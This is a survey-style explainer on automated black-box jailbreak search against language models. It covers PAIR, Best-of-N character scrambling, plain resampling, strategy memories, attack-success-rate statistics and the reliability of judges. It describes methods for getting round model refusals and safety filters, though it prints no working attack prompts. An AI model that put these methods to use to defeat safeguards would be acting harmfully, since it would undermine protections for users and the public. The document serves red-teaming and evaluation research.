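# Automated black-box jailbreak search against language models: per-goal search, strategy libraries and attack memory

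## How a black-box jailbreak search works

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. An automated jailbreak search is a program that looks for such prompts by trying a candidate on the model, scoring the reply, and using the score to write the next candidate. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. From 2023 on, researchers increasingly used a second language model to write them, and a program can now work through thousands of harmful requests without human supervision.

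NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack that a model's own user makes through the prompt to get around restrictions on the output. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, written for MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Formal definitions like these depend on the attack's purpose, so an attack that fails still counts as a jailbreak. Papers about search mostly use the word only for prompts that worked, and call the rest candidates or attempts.

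The refusals come largely from training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This makes the decision sensitive to wording. In the paper's example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded request but flatly refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. A program can exploit this weakness by repeatedly rewording a request.

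For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a clearly unsafe answer earns no reward however innocent the question sounded. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Fair ASR* that their own attack still succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5 within 20 queries each, with GPT-4o as the judge. Attackers also often face defenses other than the model's training. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity uses, so a refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it.

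### What the attacker can see

In the black-box setting, the attacker controls the prompt and sees the text of the reply. The attacker cannot access the model's weights, its internal workings or the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt). Anyone who uses a commercial model through its API, the interface through which programs send it prompts, is in this position.

Usage of the term "black-box" varies. NIST notes that query access can come with or without log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). *TASO* (2025) counts an attacker who receives them for the top tokens as black-box. Log probabilities can reveal that a compliant opening has become slightly more likely from one attempt to the next, even when both replies are refusals. An attacker who sees only the text of the replies doesn't get that information. Here,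 "black-box" means that the attacker receives only text.

White-box attacks use the model's internals. GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), follows the gradients of an open model to choose tokens for a suffix that makes an affirmative reply more likely. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG uses around 256,000 queries per request, while the paper's own black-box method uses at most 90.

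### Who runs these searches

Developers want to find failures before other people do. NIST lists automated vulnerability assessments among the evaluations that can inform how far to trust a model. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could turn attack strategies with a strong record into regression tests and rerun them on each new version.

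Outside evaluators want to measure how vulnerable models are to jailbreaks. MLCommons applies known attacks to eight open-weight models and keeps the exact attack set secret, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated searches against three Claude models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Academic researchers mostly build new search methods and compare them with old ones.

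People who want the harmful answer can use the same programs. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) point out that automated attacks scale and that anyone can run one without understanding language models. Their argument is about what is possible, not how often it happens. NIST cautions evaluators that their tests may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find.

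### The loop

Most of these programs share one loop, with three roles. The target is the model under attack. The attacker model is the language model that writes the prompts. The judge is whatever scores the replies, anything from a list of refusal phrases to another language model. In the simplest version, from Chao and colleagues, the loop runs like this:

1. A goal enters. The program takes one harmful request from a benchmark and gives it to the attacker model, with an empty history.
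2. The attacker model proposes a prompt.
3. The program sends that prompt to the target, and the target replies.
4. The judge scores the reply.
5. If the score counts as success, the program returns the prompt and stops. Otherwise it adds the prompt, reply and score to the history and goes back to step 2, until it has spent its budget.

In each round, the attacker model receives the full history of attempts, while the target receives only the current prompt. In multi-turn attacks, which build up over a conversation, the target also receives the earlier turns. Some black-box attacks have no attacker model and send fixed templates or random variations of the request.

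A program can also run many loops in parallel. Chao and colleagues ran 30 streams of at most three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues had the attacker model write several variations at once and an evaluator model discard the unpromising ones before they reached the target. Without that pruning, their search needed nearly twice as many queries. Because of pruning, a search can produce more candidates (attempts) than it sends to the target (queries), so the two are counted separately.

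Here is an invented run on one goal, with a budget of six attempts and a judge that scores from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as success:

| Attempt | Starts from | Sent to the target? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the goal | yes | 1 |
| 2 | attempt 1 | yes | 1 |
| 3 | attempt 2 | no (pruned) | none |
| 4 | attempt 2 | yes | 5 |
| 5 | attempt 4 | yes | 3 |
| 6 | attempt 4 | yes | 10 |

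The search achieved the goal with six attempts and five queries. Attempt 5 did worse than attempt 4, so the program went back to attempt 4 and revised it differently. If attempt 6 had scored 9, the budget would have run out and the goal would have counted simply as a failure.

### The loop as a search problem

After $t$ attempts on a goal $g$, the state of the search is

$$s_t = (g, h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history: every prompt so far, with its reply and score where there is one. A proposal rule $\pi$ turns the state into the next prompt, $p_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. The target $T$ returns a reply $r_{t+1} \sim T(p_{t+1})$, and the judge computes a score $J(g, r_{t+1})$. The search succeeds if some score reaches the threshold before the budget $B$ runs out. In practice $\pi$ is the attacker model together with its instructions and whatever code decides which earlier attempt to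 revise, and most of the difference between methods lies there.

The $\sim$ in front of $T$ means that the reply is a random draw, at least under the usual sampling settings, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times each. The experiment selected one of the 100 replies to each request, and a language-model judge counted the selected reply as a success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, but a search that sends 100 prompts gets some of its successes from repeated sampling alone.

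The score both steers the search and determines whether it has succeeded. A lenient judge therefore inflates the results and stops the search on a useless reply. Franco separated these roles, using a fast scorer inside the loop and a panel of five other models to re-examine each apparent success afterwards.

### Why feedback is scarce

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as search under sparse and expensive feedback. Feedback is sparse because a well-defended target refuses nearly everything. If the judge only returns yes or no, nearly every attempt is recorded as a failure, and the attacker model can't tell which attempts came close. A graded score helps only if the target's replies differ. He and colleagues suggest this may be why AutoDAN-Turbo, which picks its next strategy based on the target's last reply, performed so unevenly in their tests. It succeeded on 92% of requests against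 Llama 3.1 8B but on only 38.5% and 16% against OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose refusals are highly uniform. They did not test this explanation. However, another attack succeeded on more than 95% of requests against both gpt-oss models, so AutoDAN-Turbo's low success rates were not simply due to the models resisting every attack.

Commercial API providers limit calls to the target model through quotas and rate limits, and repeated adversarial prompts can trigger abuse detection and get an account suspended. Calls to the attacker model carry no such risk if it is an open model on the attacker's own hardware, as in Franco's study. Pruning is useful because it uses these less restricted calls to reduce the number of calls to the target. For the same reason, He and colleagues set the budget in their comparisons by calls to the target and report attacker calls separately.

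Papers measure the search budget in different units. *TRAP* (2026), another automated attack, has a budget of 10 prompts to the target per goal, while Zhang and colleagues allow 80 attempts per goal at expanding the search. The ratio of the two numbers is therefore meaningless.

### What an attack success rate counts

The standard result is the attack success rate, or ASR. For $n$ goals and a budget of $B$ tries per goal,

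$$\mathrm{ASR}@B = \frac{\text{number of goals with at least one success within } B \text{ tries}}{n}.$$

The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the search finds a working jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the name misleading in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, which can be a very different number.

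Suppose a program makes 80 attempts on each of 10 goals, 800 in all. On nine of the goals exactly one attempt works, and on the tenth none does. The ASR is 9 out of 10 goals, or 90%, while the share of attempts that worked is 9 out of 800, about 1%. Most programs stop working on a goal after the first success, which can raise the share of attempts that work but doesn't change the ASR. If each of the nine successes comes on the tenth attempt, the program makes only 170 attempts, and about 5% of them work.

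ASR can therefore be high even when the target refuses almost every prompt. Nguyen and colleagues describe the simplest case, where each try succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A prompt that works 1% of the time then has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Tries in a real search are not independent, so a search that learns from its failures should succeed more often than this formula gives, and one that keeps rewording a bad idea could succeed less often.

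The number of tries per goal can by itself decide which attack scores higher. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier paper that had reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. The paper had scored its own attack on the best of 392 replies per goal, but GCG on only one.

Some studies report a success rate whose denominator is not the number of goals. Franco divides by "attempts". For tree search, an attempt is one whole search on one goal, so the rate against Claude Opus 4.8, 667 confirmed jailbreaks in 7,826 attempts (8.5%), is still a share of goals. In the same study, a family of six fixed disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%), because each goal is counted six times. As a share of goals, that rate could be as high as 1%.

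### What passes from one goal to the next

The search described so far has a single goal. A benchmark has dozens or hundreds, and the methods differ mainly in what the program keeps from one goal to the next. We write what it keeps as $M$ and add it to the state, which becomes $s_t = (g, h_t, M)$.

In per-goal search, $M$ is always empty. The program may learn a lot over 80 attempts at one goal, but it then discards all of it. The methods of Chao and colleagues and of Mehrotra and colleagues work this way. Zhang and colleagues object that such a program may keep rediscovering the same tactic, repeating the search each time.

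In other methods, $M$ is a growing pool of prompts that worked or of strategies, which are named descriptions of a way to rephrase or frame a request. The attacker model then starts each new goal with suggestions from the pool. According to Zhang and colleagues, a pool that only grows fills up with duplicates, stale entries and lucky hits. Suppose strategy A has worked in its only trial and strategy B has worked in 12 of 20. A pool that stores whatever succeeded contains both but gives the attacker model no basis for choosing between them.

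A managed attack memory stores a trial record with each strategy, and the program uses these records to decide which strategies to try, pause or delete. Judging by these records, B is a fairly safe choice, while A is riskier but may deserve a few more trials. Zhang and colleagues proposed this three-way division to introduce their own managed memory, so their criticism of the other two categories is also an argument for it. Experiments are needed to show whether keeping these records is worthwhile.

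Carrying anything over from one goal to the next also changes what an ASR measures. In per-goal search, each result is independent, so the order of the goals doesn't matter. Once $M$ persists, the result on the fortieth goal depends on the previous thirty-nine and on any warm-up attacks run before the evaluation. *TRAP* therefore fixes the order of its goals and describes its results as sequential red teaming rather than independent restarts on each goal.

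## How judges score responses

A judge's scores guide the search and determine which attempts count as successes. If the program keeps a memory, the scores also affect what it stores, so when the judge wrongly accepts a reply on one goal, the program may reuse a useless strategy on the next.

Often the same judge guides the search and decides whether an attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues used a single language model to score replies from 1 to 10, both for their managed-memory attack, MemoAttack, and for the attacks they compared it with. A score of 10 ended the search and counted as a success. A search may find replies that the judge overrates, and the same judge then counts them as successes without anything in the results showing the mistake. A second judge that played no part in the search could catch some of these errors. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defenses,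 bars submissions from using its official judge for this reason, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

An attack doesn't necessarily rank high when the same model steers it and scores the final replies. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B for both roles with PAIR, the attack by Chao and colleagues, and PAIR ranked sixth out of eight attacks under that judge.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and model judges

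Keyword matching, the simplest method, counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it doesn't check whether the reply answers the request. In JailbreakBench's tests, a keyword judge agreed with the majority of three experts on only 56.0% of replies, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge with GPT-4 on 100 human-labeled replies. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, but the keyword judge wrongly counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

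A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labeled examples to give a verdict on a request and its reply. The most common one is a version of Llama 2 13B from HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested it on 596 human-labeled replies. It caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. In the same study, three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges were usually right when they flagged a reply, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

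A model judge is a general-purpose language model given written scoring instructions. Depending on the instructions, it gives a yes-or-no verdict or a grade.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a graded judge because they suspected that many published success rates were too high. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge therefore answers three questions. Did the model refuse ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$)? How specific is the reply, from 1 to 5 ($s$)? How convincing is it, from 1 to 5 ($c$)? The score is

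$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

Subtracting 2 from the sum of the specificity and convincingness ratings, then dividing by 8, gives a score from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets $(4+3-2)/8 = 0.625$. Any refusal gets 0. To turn these scores into a success rate, an evaluator has to choose a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so this reply would count as a success, but one with two 3s would score exactly 0.5 and fail.

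Souly and colleagues compared automated judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies on the same 0-to-1 scale. On average, keyword matching scored 0.484 above the human ratings, and PAIR's 1-to-10 rating scored 0.152 above them. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01.

Breaking the judgment into parts seems to help. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two human-labeled datasets, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. JADES, which splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, performed best. StrongREJECT came second, and JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, did noticeably worse. The developers of JADES had built one of the two datasets, but JADES also led on the other.

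Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success rather than errors. For most kinds of harm, Maple and colleagues count a reply as a violation if it either treats the harmful behavior as acceptable or gives actionable help with it. A reply that endorses a crime but contains no useful information would be a violation by that definition, but StrongREJECT would give it a 0 because its instructions treat a reply without specific help as a refusal. StrongREJECT also doesn't test whether the instructions in a reply work, so a confident but wrong answer can score well.

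### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks against the open-weight models Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. The goals were 50 requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Each attack was therefore tested on 150 pairs of model and goal. The three judges were a keyword list, a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions.

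| Attack | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The first attack in the table translates the request into languages with little training text, then translates the replies back into English. It ranks first of the eight under the keyword list and the classifier, but last under the model judge.

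To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final reply on each of the 50 goals. In 31 cases the model had only translated the request into English, apparently treating translation as the task. A translated request contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier also accepted at least 21 of these translations, since it accepted 40 of the 50 replies and only 19 were not translations.

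The 2.7% isn't a measurement of the true rate either, because the manual review covered only Vicuna and nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy with these instructions. Souly and colleagues validated StrongREJECT with a different model. Still, the translations make the keyword figure very hard to believe.

The other rows show that the judges can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict. The classifier accepted nothing from DeepInception, while the model judge accepted more than a third. Some of the difference may come from how the study selected replies. When an attack produced several replies to one goal, the keyword list and the model judge could accept any of them, but the classifier was given only one. The attacks also had unequal budgets, which alone can change a ranking, so the table can't show which attack is best.

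### How judge errors change a success rate

Two error rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. If $a$ is the true success rate and the judge sees one reply per goal, the expected reported rate, from Chouldechova and colleagues, is

$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

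They give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true success rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the reported success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, which gives $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, which gives $0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46$. Knowing that a judge is equally accurate on two systems is therefore not enough to compare them.

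Error rates do vary this much in practice. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human ones on replies from five target models. The judge's false-positive rate ranged from zero on DeepSeek-7B's replies to 18.2% on its own. But it agreed with people on only 13.4% of the DeepSeek replies because it missed most of the harmful ones, which would make DeepSeek look much safer than it was.

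The relation can also show that a measured error rate doesn't fit the data. Maple and colleagues tested their judge against 859 human-labeled replies and found that it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. At that rate, a system that never gave a bad reply would still appear unsafe about 38% of the time. But the benchmark's reported unsafe rate is 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one, so the measured error rate can't hold for the benchmark's replies. This is probably because the benchmark contains many more plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the labeled set did.

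A judge's error rate applies only to the mix of replies on which it was measured. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 78.3% of replies in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 88.3% in one of Mu's datasets and 90.1% in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*.

### How search multiplies judge errors

A search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, and one false success is enough for the goal to count as achieved. Suppose that no reply to a goal is a real success, that the judge wrongly accepts each reply with probability $f$, and that its errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues apply their formula for repeated tries to these errors, so the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^K$. With $f = 0.01$ and Zhang and colleagues' limit of 80 attempts, this is $1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$, so the judge would report success on about 55% of goals even though the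 attack never worked.

Real errors are not independent, which can raise or lower the share of goals with a false success. Replies to the same goal resemble one another, so errors tend to cluster on particular goals. In the extreme case, the judge wrongly accepts every reply on 1% of goals and none on the rest. Its false-positive rate is still 1%, but after 80 attempts per goal only 1% of goals have a false success. The 55% figure assumes independent errors, so it is an overestimate when errors cluster in this way.

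Steering, by contrast, can raise the false-positive rate during the search. The program revises the attempts that scored best, so if some of them scored well because of a quirk in the judge, later attempts will have more of that quirk. The final figure could then be higher than 55%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested for both problems. People labeled 6,642 replies from five attacks on four open-weight models, all of which a StrongREJECT judge had accepted. Errors accumulated most clearly with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the study multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that were real successes.

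The evidence on steering is weaker. One of the five attacks used the judge's score directly to choose its next prompt. But across the attacks, neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently as the search went on. The searches therefore don't appear to have become steadily better at either fooling the judge or finding more harmful replies.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of the accepted replies were false successes. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, but gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four in five apparent successes were false. The same fine-tuned judge had matched human scores closely in Souly and colleagues' own test. The results may differ because that test covered all kinds of replies,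 while this study included only those the judge had accepted, some of them after thousands of tries.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also ran four other judges on a subset of these replies, half of them harmful. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If their errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. A panel like the one Franco used can correct a mistake that only one judge makes, but it will tend to confirm mistakes that its members share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found it more useful to collect several accepted replies per goal before counting the goal as achieved.

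### What validation can settle

Many researchers check their judges against people. *GuidedBench* (2025) had two experts label 700 replies, drawn at random from 32,491. Three model judges agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of them, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (93.4%). This is good evidence that model judges can score typical replies well.

A judge can be right about most replies and still be wrong about many of those it accepts as successes, which determine the success rate. In one of Mu's datasets, only 73 of 330 replies were real successes. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but its precision was 64.7%, meaning that more than a third of the replies it marked as successes were not.

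Zhang and colleagues checked the judge more carefully than most. They took 100 replies from one target, Kimi K2.5, ten for each judge score from 1 to 10. Three outside researchers who had published on AI safety rated the replies on the same scale, without knowing the judge's score or which attack had produced each reply. The headline figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.987, measures agreement among the three experts. The judge's agreement with their average was 0.972, on a similar scale where 1 is perfect. The judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.55 points on average, and 92% were within one point.

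This shows that the judge can tell bad replies from good ones across the whole scale, but it doesn't show how many of the declared successes were false. Only a score of 10 counted as success, and the sample contains just ten of those. Even if all ten were genuine, the share of false successes overall could still be up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

The even spread of scores also affects the agreement figures, because correlations like these tend to be higher when the replies cover the whole range than when most of them sit at one end. A one-point error counts as close agreement in this check, but at the threshold it changes the result. If the judge gives a 10 to a reply that deserves a 9, the search stops and the goal is wrongly counted as achieved.

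The experts' average was higher than the judge's score on 74 replies and lower on 17, which suggests that the judge is strict. But the maximum score is 10, so on the ten declared successes, which the judge scored 10, the experts could only match the judge or go lower. They matched it on only nine replies in the whole sample, so at least one declared success had an expert average below 10. That may mean only that one expert gave it a 9, which would hardly make the reply harmless. The strict threshold counts in the study's favor, since a reply that just misses a 10 may still be a serious failure of the target.

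The sample also can't show whether the judge is equally reliable on the other two targets, MiniMax M2.1 and Qwen3.5, or across attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately by target and by attack, because unequal errors can make targets or attacks appear to differ when they don't. Zhang and colleagues used the same judge for every attack, which removes only the errors that affect all attacks equally.

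A direct check would take fairly little work. Experts had already rated 100 replies, and labeling all 143 of MemoAttack's declared successes on Kimi K2.5 would take less than 1.5 times as much work. Labeling the rival attacks' successes too would show whether the judge had favored one attack over another.

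## Searching afresh for each goal

The simplest search sends the request unchanged and, if the target model refuses, sends it again. It has no attacker model and doesn't use earlier replies. It can still succeed because the target's replies vary between tries.

### Asking again

If each reply succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $K$ replies fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, the earlier formula for repeated tries. With $p = 0.01$, the search has a 50% chance of success after 69 tries and a 90% chance after 230.

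This formula is for a single goal. A benchmark's ASR averages over goals with different values of $p$, so benchmarks with the same average success rate per try can have different ASRs after many tries. Suppose that average is 1% and each goal gets 90 tries. If every goal has $p = 0.01$, the ASR is 60%. If half the goals have $p = 0.02$ and the rest are impossible, it is 42%. If a tenth of the goals have $p = 0.1$ and the rest are impossible, it is 10%, and more tries can't raise it above that.

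Real benchmarks show this effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. Each goal taken alone followed the formula, but the average over all goals rose much more slowly, roughly as

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}@K) \approx aK^{-b}.$$

A curve of this kind, called a power law, arises when a small number of goals have a very low $p$ and remain unsolved long after the others are solved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ when the density of goals near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. A smaller $b$ means more goals are nearly impossible. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than any power law. Every goal was solved within the budget, so there was no group of very hard goals to slow the rise in the average.

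### How strong plain resampling is

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, which makes replies far more random than usual. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. The requests came from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, in which the best method reached 88% on the same model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

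Many of the requests ask for things that a model could provide without breaking any provider's policy, which weakens this result. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Chu and colleagues had already reported a 31% success rate from a single reply to each unaltered request, so some of the successes counted in the 83% did not require a jailbreak.

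The resampling experiment by Nguyen and colleagues was a harder test. They sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, and with one reply per request, none of their three judges counted any reply as a success. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the model judge counted a success for half of the requests, the trained classifier for 80% and the keyword list for all of them. One author read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%.

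Under the same model judge, the best of the study's eight attacks on Llama 2 reached 30%, and PAIR reached 8%. Plain resampling therefore beat every attack, but it got far more replies per goal than the best attack, which got one, or PAIR, which got at most nine. A fair comparison would give resampling and the attack the same number of replies, as both Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

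The three invented benchmarks help explain why temperature also matters. On another set of 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered $p$ for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. This hardly changed the average, but it gave more requests some chance of success, and 49 tries were enough to exploit it.

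### Changing the prompt at random

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) adds a second source of variation by randomly altering the request before each try. It scrambles some characters, capitalizes some letters and adds character noise, while keeping the text readable. A judge scores each reply, and the search stops at the first success or after $N$ tries. Like plain resampling, it uses nothing from earlier replies.

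With $N = 10{,}000$ tries, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Against Claude, the success rate had already reached 41% after 100 tries.

Hughes and colleagues read every reply that the judge had flagged, which guards against the false successes that accumulated with Best-of-N in later tests. However, their standard was broad, since they counted any relevant information, even if it was incomplete. The review may also have made some success rates too low, because the search on a goal stopped once a reply was flagged. If they then rejected that reply, the goal counted as a failure even if a later try would have worked.

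Hughes and colleagues also sent the unaltered requests 500 times to separate the effect of altering the text from that of repetition. With the same number of tries, Best-of-N reached 24% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% against GPT-4o and 68% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those rates were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times as high as with plain resampling, which implies that resampling alone reached about 7%, 2.5% and 19%. The benchmarks, judges and temperatures differ from those in the Llama 2 experiments, so the results can't be compared closely. Still, plain resampling looks much weaker against these newer models.

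Most of Best-of-N's variation seems to come from the prompts. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the replies, the success rate fell by only 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They found no link between the kind of alteration and the content of the request. The target models also failed to identify any difference between lists of altered prompts that had worked and lists of those that had not.

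A prompt that succeeds once in a Best-of-N search often fails when sent again. Hughes and colleagues resampled successful prompts 100 times each at temperature 1. The prompts worked 46% of the time on average against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 15% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a goal as achieved only if all $K$ tries succeed. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^K$. With $p = 0.46$ and ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%, while the chance of ten successes is 0.04%. Evaluators can use the first number if they are concerned with an attacker who needs one harmful answer, and the second if they are concerned with someone who wants a prompt that works every time.

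### Predicting larger budgets

Running 10,000 tries per goal is expensive, so Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000. On text prompts, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

Later work disputes the shape of the curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each goal's $p$ as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Averaging the formula for repeated tries over this distribution gives a predicted ASR for any budget. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried the same approach on a more elaborate attack and found a poor fit. The attack succeeded on nearly all 100 tries for some goals but never succeeded for a large share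 of them, so the paper had to add a separate group of goals with $p = 0$.

But 100 failures aren't enough to tell whether a goal is impossible or has $p = 0.001$. At that rate, all 100 tries fail about 90% of the time, yet 10,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. The forecast for a large budget therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the goals for which every try in the small run failed.

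Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent of the power law is not constant and drifts as the number of tries grows. Biroli also separates two budgets that other studies tend to merge, the number of altered prompts ($N$) and the number of replies to each ($M$). If $p_a$ is the success probability of altered prompt $a$, the chance of success on one goal is

$$1-\left[\,\mathbb{E}_a\,(1-p_a)^M\right]^N,$$

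where $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over possible alterations. For a fixed number of queries, a new alteration is on average at least as good as another reply to an old one, because a hopeless prompt wastes every further try. Biroli finds that several replies per prompt can nevertheless use computing power more efficiently.

Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 alterations per goal, predicted the success rates at 10,000. Most of these experiments added noise to the target's internal representation of the text, which a black-box attacker cannot do, though a smaller check with altered characters supported the same structure. Biroli's model assumes that every alteration is an independent draw, so these results do not extend to attacks like PAIR.

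### PAIR: revising from the last reply

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attack by Chao and colleagues, replaces random changes with an attacker model that reads the target's replies. Each parallel stream runs the basic loop described at the start as a separate conversation with the attacker model. A stream begins with one of three sets of instructions, each based on a different approach to persuasion. After a failure, the attacker model writes a short assessment of what to improve before writing the next prompt.

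In the published algorithm, the judge's score is only yes or no, so all failed attempts score the same. The attacker model has to infer from the target model's reply whether an attempt nearly succeeded.

For a fixed number of queries, more streams mean fewer rounds in each. Chao and colleagues tested streams of up to 12 rounds, using the open models Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna as the target. Successes were most likely on the first or second query, and further rounds added less and less, so the team settled on 30 streams of three rounds.

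With those settings, up to 30 of the 90 queries are first drafts, which the attacker model writes before it gets any feedback. PAIR therefore gets some of its successes as Best-of-N does, by sampling many varied prompts and keeping one that works, and these successes don't show how much the revisions contribute.

PAIR's success rate fell from 93% to 87% without the self-assessments. This difference could be chance, since the PAIR paper elsewhere reports 88% for what appears to be the same full configuration. Removing the example prompts from the attacker model's instructions had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 76%.

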